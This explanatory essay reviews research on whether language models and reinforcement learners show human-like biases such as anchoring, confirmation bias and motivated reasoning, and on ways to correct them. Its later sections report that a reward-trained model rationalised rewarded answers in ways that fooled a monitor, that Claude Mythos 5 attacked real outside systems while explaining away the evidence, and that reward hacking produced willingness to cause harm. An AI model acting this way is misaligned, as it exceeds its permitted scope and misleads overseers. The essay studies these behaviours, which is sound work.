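Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To test whether this made them less biased, Kraishan set limits on how many tokens, or pieces of words, they could use for reasoning. The models often ignored these limits or used very few of the tokens they were allowed, so Kraishan also recorded how many they used.

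| Model | Average tokens used with a limit of 1,024 | With a limit of 8,192 | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 620 | A higher limit led to somewhat more reasoning |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | Almost no difference between limits above 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,617 | Often went over 1,024, and reasoned even with a limit of 0 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,436 | Often went over 1,024, and reasoned even with a limit of 0 |

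No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. Kraishan also compared each reasoning model with a version that didn't reason, or with a similar model from the same developer. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four comparisons, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In Claude and GPT-5.1, more reasoning moved the average score slightly further from the human direction. Anchoring stayed in the human direction even when the models reasoned most.

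The manager tests are a poor check on the theory that anchoring comes from stopping too early, even though their results seem to conflict with its prediction that anchoring should shrink quickly as computing time increases. More thought can bring a model closer to the truth when it estimates the height of a mountain, but not when it decides how much a fictional company should spend on promotion, because that question has no true answer. The tests also used modest amounts of reasoning, and today's leading models can reason for much longer. A better test would use factual questions and much larger differences in the amount of reasoning.

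### Tracing an anchor through the network

A model's answers can show that it anchors but not how. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible. They gave four models 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained a low number, a high number or a string of Xs. In one example, the right answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high anchor was 49.

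All four models' answers shifted towards the anchors, but by very different amounts. In the instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a high anchor raised the average answer by 20% of the range of options, which would be about 7 days in the example above. The shift would be less than a day in the tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The untuned versions of both models anchored too, which is further evidence that pretraining is enough to produce this bias.

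The researchers then estimated how much each connection between parts of the network contributed to the effect. To check these estimates, they ran a model on the version with Xs, but overwrote the activity in all but the connections that had seemed most important with activity from the anchored version. If the model still answered as though it had seen no anchor, the connections left unchanged must have accounted for most of the effect.

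Leaving just 5% of the connections untouched undid 92% of the effect of a low anchor in untuned Qwen, but only 41% in tuned Llama. Within a given model, about two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors. The most important connections were mostly in the first half of Llama's layers and in the middle and later layers of Qwen.

Tuning also changed which connections mattered most. When the researchers used the top 5% of connections from tuned Qwen in the untuned version, this undid only 29% of the low anchor's effect. So even if pretraining creates the tendency to anchor, later training can change how it works.

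None of this closely matches a known human mechanism. If the cause were insufficient adjustment, we might expect to find a series of estimates moving away from the anchor. Owusu and colleagues didn't look for one, and the models had to answer immediately with a single letter. If the cause were selective recall, the models should recall different facts for low and high anchors, so it is slightly surprising that the two share so many connections, though the same connections could carry different facts.

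A simpler possibility is that the models were partly copying. The anchor was always one of the nine options, so a model could be more likely to choose it just because the same number had appeared shortly before. Copying would also explain why the slot machine sentence affected the models even though it didn't ask them to compare anything with the number. Human estimates seem to change very little in response to numbers that are merely present in the surroundings.

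According to Owusu and colleagues, earlier work by two of them found that an anchor sways a model that is unsure of its answer but not one that is confident, whether or not the answer is correct. People similarly anchor more on quantities they know little about. But almost any system that combines existing information with a possible hint would behave this way, so the similarity is weak evidence about the mechanism.

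Valencia-Clavijo used another method, removing parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer. The results were inconsistent. In one small model, a higher anchor usually raised the estimates even though the anchor's measured contribution fell. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that this method can't reveal what happens inside the network.

### Are these really biases?

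The philosopher David Thorstad thinks researchers have been too quick to call language models biased. One of his examples in *Cognitive bias in large language models* is a 2023 study by Lin and Ng, who trained a model to read descriptions of two drugs and classify how the drugs interact. The model had five labels to choose from, including "no interaction". Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They expected an unbiased model, given no information about the drugs, to choose each label 20% of the time. After training on the full set of examples, the model chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time, which Lin and Ng called availability bias.

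Thorstad objects that about 85% of the interactions in the data had that label. A model with no information about a particular case should rely on what is usually true, just as a doctor who knows nothing about a patient should assume the patient doesn't have a rare disease. If anything, the model relied too little on what it had learned. The 20% standard is also arbitrary. If the researchers had combined the four kinds of interaction under one label, an "unbiased" model would have had to predict "no interaction" 50% of the time.

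This objection seems right, and it leaves little evidence that language models have an availability bias. Kraishan didn't find one either. But neither study closely resembles the original experiments on people, so models may still misjudge how common things are when they have to recall examples.

Thorstad makes a similar point about anchoring. Paying attention to a number is a bias only if the number has more influence than it should have as evidence. A house buyer who offers more because the asking price is high may be reasoning well, since asking prices are some evidence of what houses are worth.

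By this standard, the manager tests are weak evidence of anchoring. If someone asks a manager whether she intends to allocate more than 87% of a budget, she may reasonably conclude that 87% is a normal amount. Kraishan's results and the 2024 survey both have this problem because they used the same kind of question. The slot machine experiment is much stronger evidence, because the machine's number has no bearing on how many days something takes, yet all four models' answers moved towards it.

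The objection doesn't rule out framing bias either. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Like the human subjects of the original study, the language models favoured different treatment programmes depending on whether the question described how many people would live or how many would die. Thorstad accepts that this is a genuine and undesirable bias. Kraishan's results suggest that newer models may err in the opposite direction, but their answers still depend on the wording when they shouldn't.

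Some results may come from details of the test that have nothing to do with the bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models don't hold up. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the order of the options and averaging the results, as Owusu and colleagues did. Even then, a handful of scenarios may not be enough to show that a model has a general tendency. This is the main weakness of Kraishan's study, which used five.

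### What language models can tell us about a brain-like AI

The six small language models in Valencia-Clavijo's study add to the evidence that anchoring doesn't require human motives, because they had learned only to predict text.

Anchoring in language models doesn't show that a brain-like AI would anchor too. If language models anchor because numbers tend to recur in text, an AI that learned mainly by acting in the world might not pick up the habit. It could still anchor for another reason, such as stopping its calculations too early. The experiments on language models give only weak evidence about that, because nobody has shown that language models and people anchor for the same reason.

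Even if recent language models seem to lack a bias, we also can't assume that a brain-like AI would lack it. Chatbot tuning may have suppressed or reversed some human errors, and developers might train a brain-like AI differently. Still, the reversed scores make it seem doubtful that a system trained on human text will end up with every human bias.

These experiments are least informative about motivated reasoning. A model that plays a marketing manager has no stake in whether the campaign succeeds. Even a high score for confirmation bias wouldn't show that the model wanted its first opinion to be right, since it might have learned to defend opinions by imitating human writing. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers would have to give a model a reason to prefer one conclusion and then see whether that changed what it believed.

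## Does training by reward give AI systems biases of their own?

Training by reward is the closest researchers have come to giving an AI system a reason to prefer one conclusion over another, but none of the systems they have trained this way is very close to a brain-like AGI. Simple programs that learn which slot machine to play are easy to analyse, but they have no thoughts to keep or drop. Language models can reason in words about their own plans, although reward shapes them only after pretraining.

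Reward training adjusts the same network that holds a language model's knowledge, so it could change the model's beliefs directly, whereas in Byrnes's theory reward affects the world model only indirectly. A language model might therefore be more prone to wishful thinking than a brain-like AGI, or prone to it for a different reason.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

Psychologists often study reward learning by having people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. After each payout, a learner updates its estimate of what the machine is worth:

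new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payout − old estimate)

This rule usually fits people's choices better with two learning rates, a higher one for payouts that are better than expected and a lower one for payouts that are worse. Suppose the rates are 0.3 and 0.1, and a machine pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. If a learner starts with the correct estimate of 0.5, a win raises it to 0.65 but a loss lowers it only to 0.45, so the estimate tends to rise. It stops rising on average at 0.75, where a win adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a loss subtracts 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. That is 50% above the machine's true value, even though the learner has seen every payout.

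In general, if p is the chance of a win and b is the higher rate divided by the lower one, the estimate settles around:

V = bp / (bp + 1 − p)

Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, review experiments of this kind and report the same asymmetry in many settings and several species. The asymmetry makes learners too optimistic about their own choices. When people can also see what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reverses for that machine, and they learn more from its losses than from its wins. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* therefore interprets the asymmetry as a tendency to confirm one's own choice, not as general optimism.

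This looks like a basic form of motivated reasoning, and desire may be involved. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* proposes that when feedback might be false, people can dismiss a loss as a lie and accept a win as the truth. But the asymmetry could also be a side effect of how researchers analyse the data. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, a study of a gambling task, the bias disappeared when the analysis allowed people's learning rates to change over time. The two analyses fitted about equally well. The one that found a bias was the better fit for 55 participants, and the one that didn't was the better fit for 54.

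### Why a biased learner can earn more

In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) found that simulated learners with a confirmation bias often did better than an unbiased learner, even though they misjudged what their options were worth. The biased learners saw the payouts of both machines and learned more from whatever confirmed their choice. The unbiased learner averaged all the payouts it had seen.

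When the learners always picked the machine they rated higher, the unbiased one earned about 0.2% more. When the researchers made the choices increasingly random, the biased learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and then 5.5% more.

The bias helps because it exaggerates the difference between the machines. Take one machine that pays 65% of the time and another that pays 35%. An unbiased learner comes to value them at about 0.65 and 0.35. A learner with rates of 0.35 for confirming payouts and 0.15 for the others will value them at about 0.81 and 0.19, provided it nearly always plays the better machine. In the simulations, the chance of choosing the better machine depended on the gap between the two values and the noise β:

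chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/β))

With a β of 0.2, the unbiased gap of 0.30 gives an 82% chance and the biased gap of 0.62 gives 96%.

Too much bias is harmful, though. A learner that starts with a run of bad luck may come to prefer the worse machine, then learn mainly from the payouts that support this preference. Lefebvre and colleagues worked out how large b must be for this false belief to persist in a learner that always plays its favourite machine. The threshold is 1.5 if the machines pay 60% and 40% of the time, and 9 if they pay 90% and 10%. So the learner is most likely to get stuck when the machines are similar, which is when the mistake loses the least reward.

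The benefit has other limits. When a learner sees only the payout of the machine it chose, whether optimism helps depends on how often the machines pay. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* notes that the advantage is smaller when payouts change over time. The simulations also reward only the choice between two machines. If each play cost 0.7, the biased learner would still play a machine worth 0.65. Similarly, an AI with this bias might be good at choosing the better of two research plans but fail to notice that neither was worth pursuing.

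Evolution may have favoured the bias anyway. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated populations of learners evolving in various environments, and learning more from good news was stable in many of those environments. *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms* (ENS, 2022), a summary of Palminteri and Lebreton's review published by Palminteri's university, suggests adding such biases to AI algorithms to improve them. In a simple learner, programmers could remove this bias by setting the two learning rates equal in the source code, but an AI might develop the bias without anyone writing it in.

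### Artificial learners that develop the bias by themselves

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, on a version of the slot machine task. The prompt listed the payouts so far and asked which machine to play next, so the model had to learn from the prompt, without any change to its network. Learning rates of 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad news best fitted its choices. At those rates, a machine that paid half the time would seem to pay about 90% of the time. People show the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

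The pattern reversed for machines the model hadn't chosen, as it does in people, and disappeared when the prompt attributed a play to someone else. Claude could have learned all of this from human writing.

Schubert and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in many games of this kind. These networks saw only choices, payouts and some basic information about the game. They earned more than both Claude and people and showed all three patterns. So training by reward can produce behaviour that looks like a human bias without human text or feelings.

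It is less clear that the behaviour is an error. Training of this kind tends to produce nearly ideal learners, and Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is rational in these tasks. An ideal learner also changes its estimates less as evidence accumulates. The gambling study suggests that an analysis with fixed learning rates can make this decline look like optimism, so the small networks might not be biased.

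Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found a similar asymmetry in four other language models, with average learning rates of 0.48 for confirming payouts and 0.17 for the rest. The models also made an error that is harder to defend, often valuing a machine by how it compared with the one beside it. A machine paying $18 next to one paying $15 could seem better than a machine paying $21 next to one paying $24. This lowered their earnings when they later chose between machines from different pairs. Gemma-7B, a Google model with no training after pretraining, made the same error when the prompt spelled out which machine had done better in each round, so this bias doesn't require reward training.

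Outside gambling tasks, models can show the opposite asymmetry. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), language models underreacted to signals that agreed with their existing beliefs and overreacted to signals that contradicted them. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models changed their predictions about patients more when the evidence got worse than when it improved by a matching amount. These models were not judging the results of their own choices, which may be why they didn't favour good news.

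Later training doesn't consistently make language models more optimistic either. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared how well two versions of a Qwen model, one with instruction tuning and one without, judged research proposals. Both recognised only about 19% of the proposals that experts considered unsound, so most of this optimism was there before tuning.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026) reached a different conclusion in *OptimismBench*. They asked models for the probability of a success and, separately, of the matching failure, then added the two percentages and subtracted 100. They counted a positive score as optimism, and 14 of 16 models had one. Developers' later training raised the score in all four pairs of Llama models and lowered it in all five pairs of Qwen models.

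However, a positive score shows only that a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions. A model that gives a student a 60% chance of passing an exam and a 50% chance of failing scores +10, but so does one that gives a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. The study is therefore good evidence that later training changes models' probability judgements, but not that it makes them optimistic.

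### Giving too much weight to early experience

Deep reinforcement learning uses reward to train a large neural network, for example to play video games or control a simulated robot. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that networks trained this way tend to rely on their early experience and ignore useful evidence that comes later. They named this the primacy bias, after a similar effect in people.

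"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" traces AI systems' tendency to rely too heavily on early experience to training on a growing record of experience. At first the record is short, so the network trains on the same few events many times and learns their accidental details as if they were rules. For example, a system that happened to score its first points in one corner of the screen might keep going back there. Periodically resetting part of the network consistently improved performance, presumably because the reset part could learn again from a much longer record.

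In both the primacy bias and anchoring, whatever comes first has too much influence. But an anchor can be a random number, whereas early experience is real evidence that the system counts too heavily. Anchoring also distorts a single estimate without harming the ability to learn, which the primacy bias does harm. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have moved away from the original explanation of the primacy bias towards measurable faults in the network, such as neurons that stop responding and connection strengths that grow too large. If people anchor because they stop adjusting their estimate too early, more thinking should reduce the effect, but more training on the same early events could make the primacy bias worse.

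The primacy bias can make a system overlearn early failures as easily as early successes, so it isn't a form of wishful thinking. It matters for a brain-like AGI mainly because such an AI would also learn from a growing store of experience. Whether the AI had this bias would depend on how its network stayed able to learn, not on its motivations.

### Reasoning towards the answer that earned a reward

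A more direct test of motivated reasoning is to train a model to prefer one answer and then ask it to consider the opposite. Howe and Carroll (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, a small language model, in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used five versions of the training. One rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded it for recommending, respectively, the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff and the larger delayed payoff.

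The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. For every question, the researchers generated 16 responses, scored them, and trained the model towards the best response and away from the worst. They went through the training questions ten times.

The researchers then tested the model on new questions, giving it written principles that were the opposite of what training had rewarded. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs was given principles that favoured long-term benefit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1, for a genuine attempt to apply the principles, to 5, for reasoning that worked towards a conclusion already chosen. To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand. The researcher's ratings matched Gemini's exactly on 27 examples and were within one point on 46.

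In all five versions, the model followed the principles less as training went on, and its reasoning became more motivated. One model that chose the immediate payoff played down the larger, delayed one, saying it might not need that payoff in a year. Another decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead people to fight racism. Such reasoning could mislead a small AI monitor, which sometimes approved an answer after reading the reasoning even though it had correctly rejected the same answer without it.

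The safe and risky versions started out identical and were given the same kind of question, but each produced arguments for whichever option had earned it rewards. A habit copied from human text wouldn't explain why their arguments favored opposite options.

Howe and Carroll ran each version of the experiment only once, on one small model. In the main test, the prompt also asked the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles, which probably encouraged it to make excuses for that answer. When the researchers removed this step, the model obeyed the principles more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. The ratings of motivated reasoning may also partly reflect disobedience, since reasoning that ends by breaking the principles is likely to look strained.

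It is also unclear whether the model believed its excuses. The training rewarded whole responses, so it could have taught the model to write whatever text tends to precede a rewarded answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) warns against assuming that a model's written reasoning produces its answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and seeing whether the answer changes. If the excuses made no difference to the answer, they would be more like a public justification of a decision than the reasoning that led to it.

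### A model that explained away the evidence

A more serious case involved a far more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models, including Mythos 5, had gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the exercises had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the systems it was attacking were simulated, despite a great deal of evidence that they were real.

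Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the evidence pointed to a real system in only about 1% of cases. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't discuss the question in the rest.

These figures probably exaggerate the bias. The original model had good reason to expect a simulation because its instructions implied one, and the separate copies lacked that context. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether the evidence looked real, but for the original model they counted only what it happened to write.

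In another experiment, the model's behavior is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic returned to the moment when the model committed to its plan and changed the preceding text to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of responses acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful step about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. It did abandon its original route when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

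A desire to finish the task could explain this, but the model also seemed to continue partly because it had already been continuing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. This resembles the sunk cost fallacy at least as much as wishful thinking.

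Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training but didn't find a single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reward training but didn't become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the rewards weren't teaching it directly. This could be consistent with Howe and Carroll's results, despite the apparent conflict. Their model made excuses when its instructions conflicted with what training had rewarded. If such conflicts are rare during Anthropic's training, a tendency to make excuses could grow without showing up much in the training records.

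There is better evidence that reward can give a language model something like a desire. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn rewards. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores, and in simulations it was willing to take harmful actions to succeed. It did not behave as badly before this training. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its ordinary training contributed to the real incidents. However, the experiment measured the model's behavior and did not test whether its beliefs became distorted.

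### Is sycophancy the counterpart of motivated reasoning?

Herd expects language-model agents to be less prone to motivated reasoning than people. In his view, these agents don't choose their thoughts by estimating how rewarding each one will be, and they lack the pride, competitiveness and shame that make people defend their beliefs. He thinks the motivated reasoning they do show is mostly imitated from human writing.

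Herd makes an exception for the effects of reward training. If people's ratings of a model's answers determine its reward, the model will lean towards what the raters wanted to hear. He therefore regards sycophancy towards users as the language model's counterpart of motivated reasoning. He expects it to make models inaccurate but not to give them bad aims, though he says he isn't sure.

Reward training could plausibly give AI systems biases of their own. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI agents' reasoning easier to audit, warns that such training can teach a model to satisfy the user instead of improving its reasoning, and cites earlier work in which models deferred to users against their own evidence. But this sycophancy differs from motivated reasoning, which distorts what the reasoner believes. A sycophant may only be saying things it doesn't believe, like a shop assistant who praises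 every coat a customer tries on while knowing which ones look terrible.

Howe and Carroll's experiment supports part of Herd's view. Their models had no obvious pride to protect, yet they argued for whatever training had rewarded. This wasn't sycophancy, because the written principles set out exactly what the person in charge wanted, and the models made excuses to do something else. The result suggests that models have a broader tendency to reason towards rewarded answers, and that sycophancy is the form this takes when training rewarded pleasing the user.

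Claude Mythos 5 doesn't fit the description of a sycophant well either, because nobody had asked it to attack real companies. Its audience may have mattered, since it acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. But even in the private notes it usually denied the harm, so a wish to look good to its operators can't be the whole explanation.

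The idea of an echo better explains biases that were present before any reward training, such as the optimism about research proposals. It doesn't explain why motivated reasoning increased as Howe and Carroll rewarded their models. Herd's hope that such biases would only make models inaccurate looks too optimistic. A model that wouldn't knowingly harm a real company may still harm one if it persuades itself that the company is simulated.

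Herd expects less motivated reasoning in language models mainly because they don't select thoughts by their expected reward. A brain-like AGI would select them this way, so by his argument it should be more prone to motivated reasoning than language models are, even if its programmers left out pride and shame.

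## Can training, prompting or the AI's own effort correct these biases?

Methods such as practice, feedback and a well-timed question can help people learn to make fewer biased judgements, and would be easy to try on an AI. The human trials also show that a good remedy should have lasting effects and work on problems that the training didn't cover.

### An hour of training for people

A single training session can reduce several biases for months. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people in Pittsburgh either watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and suggested ways to avoid them. Game players also faced situations designed to elicit the biases, received feedback on how biased their decisions had been, and got more practice.

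The researchers tested people before the session, immediately after it, and either 8 weeks later, for the first three biases in the table below, or 12 weeks later, for the others. The table gives each improvement in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically differ. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Bias | Game, immediately | Game, weeks later | Video, immediately | Video, weeks later |
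|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Judging how likely something is by how typical it looks | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Assuming that others think and feel as one does oneself | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

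In the first experiment, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising the biases immediately afterwards, but the players had become less biased. The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't taught, with an effect size of 0.79 immediately and 0.65 eight weeks later.

However, everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement could come from retaking a similar test. Retaking a test can't explain the game's advantage over the video on confirmation bias, since both groups took the same tests. But the game and the video did equally well on anchoring, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of retaking a test.

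### Does it work when nobody mentions bias?

*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the same game on 290 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. One of the game's lessons described a cake that turned out well with honey, margarine and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. Players learned that they could test whether the honey was responsible by baking another cake without it and keeping everything else the same.

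In a separate class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The engine was almost certain to fail in the cold, but students could see this clearly only if they compared two graphs with different scales. Nobody told them that the case was related to the game.

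Of the students who had already played, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who hadn't. The effect showed no clear sign of fading in students who had played more than six weeks earlier. But students were grouped by when they had played rather than at random, and the trained group also did better on a short test of reflective thinking. More careful students may have signed up early, or the game may have made them more careful. The gap was wider (50.0% against 85.7%) among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, who should have been more alike. The training probably helped, but most trained students still made the wrong choice.

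Reviews of the wider research are more cautious. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 adequate studies that tested people at least two weeks after training. Only one of them checked whether the benefit carried over to realistic behaviour in a different setting. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to say such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

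*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The online guide *what actually helps*, which appears to describe the same analysis, gives the average effect as about 0.26 standard deviations. At that size, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students, instead of 50%.

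Longer courses may achieve more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students who took a one-semester class with students in philosophy classes that didn't include the training. Four biases were smaller in the trained students, with effect sizes above 0.80 that lasted up to 16 months. The training didn't reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails.

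### Consider the opposite

Many training programmes include a version of what psychologists call "consider the opposite", which means asking oneself why a first judgement could be wrong. Someone who sees an old car advertised for $8,000 and thinks the price is about right would list reasons why it might be too high, such as worn tyres or a previous accident. If anchoring works by bringing to mind facts that support the anchor, as the selective recall explanation holds, this exercise should help by bringing to mind facts against it too. The technique reduced anchoring in a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom.

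Warning people seems to do much less. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* reports a replication that found evidence against warnings changing how far people adjust from their own starting points. Yet *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, reports that anchoring is weaker or absent when experimenters use incentives or debiasing techniques. A likely reason for the difference is that people learn from a warning that they may be wrong but not in which direction, whereas they can learn the direction from a list of reasons why a price is too high.

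### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to assign the name Sara or John to each word in a list. It assigned Sara to words such as "home" and "children", and John to words such as "salary" and "office". When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional stereotypes.

In another example, the model confidently picked the person most likely to have a disease, and pointed out only after the follow-up question that the disease appeared to be fictional. It also described the theory that too much choice makes people less satisfied, but didn't mention how disputed the evidence is until the follow-up question, when it did so immediately. Hills ran each example more than ten times, with similar results.

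The idea comes from research on people. Hills describes an experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people to make an estimate, think about how it might be wrong, and then estimate again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy roughly ten times as much as asking for a second estimate without this step.

Hills shows that a model's first answer can leave out relevant information the model has learned. But he reports conversations rather than bias scores, and all his examples begin with a flawed answer, so a model that found fault with everything it wrote would do just as well. It would be more informative to ask the follow-up question after correct answers too, and count how often the model abandons them.

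*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, all well behind today's leading models. The prompts worked best against the tendency to choose whichever option came first, improving the score by 40.5%. They raised accuracy on questions about social stereotypes by 5.9%, but lowered it by 4.4% on a group of judgement biases that included anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy.

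The 40.5% improvement is a little less impressive than it looks. If p is the share of questions on which a model picks the first option, its score is:

score = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The prompts made the models favour the first option less, but we can't tell from the score whether they eliminated the bias. A model that chose at random would have picked the first option 36.8% of the time in these tests and scored only 0.74. A model that picked it half the time would have scored a perfect 1 despite still favouring it.

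The worse results on judgement biases may be due to overcorrection. Huang and colleagues counted a judgement as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the same question without the biasing element. Suppose a model would normally allocate 50% of a budget, and a high anchor raises this to 70%. If a warning makes it choose 30%, its answer is just as far off in the other direction and still counts as inaccurate.

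### Haggling with a stubborn seller

Warning language models about anchoring helps them somewhat when they bargain. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate the prices of 161 second-hand items. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to anchor the buyer by opening with a price above its target. In others, they also told the buyer about this tactic.

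The table applies the average results to an example item that the seller hopes to sell for $200 and the buyer hopes to get for $100.

| Model playing both sides | Ordinary price | Seller uses an anchor | Buyer knows about the tactic | Share of the increase that the warning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $195 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 | 24% |
| Llama 3 | $141 | $185 | $171 | 30% |
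| Qwen2.5 | $169 | $197 | $183 | 49% |

The warning helped every model, but each recovered less than half of what it had lost to the anchor. Some of that loss may not be due to bias, because a seller who opens high may also bargain harder, and even a perfectly rational buyer might have to pay such a seller more.

Takenami and colleagues also found that o1 and QwQ, two models that reason at length before replying, were less susceptible to the anchor. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that more reasoning didn't reduce anchoring. Perhaps the results differ because the manager tests had no right answers to work out. But o1 and QwQ differ from the other models in more than how long they reason. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying how much one model reasons while it bargains against the same seller.

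### Changing what happens inside the model

Huang and colleagues also tried steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it works on an answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they encouraged a mental shortcut or cautioned against it. They recorded the activity each prompt produced and used the differences to find a direction associated with the bias. Then they pushed the activity in the opposite direction while the model answered new questions.

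Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%, so a model that had given 20 biased answers out of 100 would give about 14. Llama performed almost as well as before on 25 tests of other abilities, but steering against judgement biases lowered Qwen's performance by up to 19 percentage points. The steering directions in the two models were almost unrelated, so engineers would have to find them separately for each model.

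These directions may not represent the biases themselves. They came from prompts that recommended or discouraged shortcuts, so they might instead represent advice about shortcuts, and a model could have a bias without any such advice. In a brain-like AI, engineers would also have to keep updating the directions as the AI learned.

Further training could change the tendency permanently, at least in a model that doesn't keep learning afterwards. The evidence is thin and mixed. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which artificial training examples reduced sycophancy and another in which instruction tuning made some biases stronger. Kraishan's negative framing scores may be the result of training that overcorrected.

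A model could also learn to give the right answer only when a question looks like a famous psychology experiment. A good check would be to train a model on some forms of a bias and test it on others, in tasks that don't mention bias, as the trials on people did.

### A check that runs whether or not the AI wants it

Herd proposes building the remedy into the ordinary code that runs a language-model agent. Before the agent settles on an important decision or belief, the code would prompt the model, or a separate copy of it, to judge whether it needs a closer look. If so, the code would make the model search for evidence and arguments against its preferred answer.

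Herd thinks a belief becomes distorted mainly because the agent has examined more evidence on one side than the other. The check should therefore make the agent examine about as much evidence against the belief as it has already examined for it. Lowering the agent's confidence would take less work, but nobody knows how much to lower it, so the agent could easily overcompensate.

The check needn't add much computation if the agent uses it selectively. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a decision normally takes 20 calls to the model. The agent uses one more call each time to decide whether a review is worthwhile, and a full review takes another 20. If one decision in 20 gets a review, the average rises to 22 calls, an increase of 10%. Reviewing every decision would double the number of calls.

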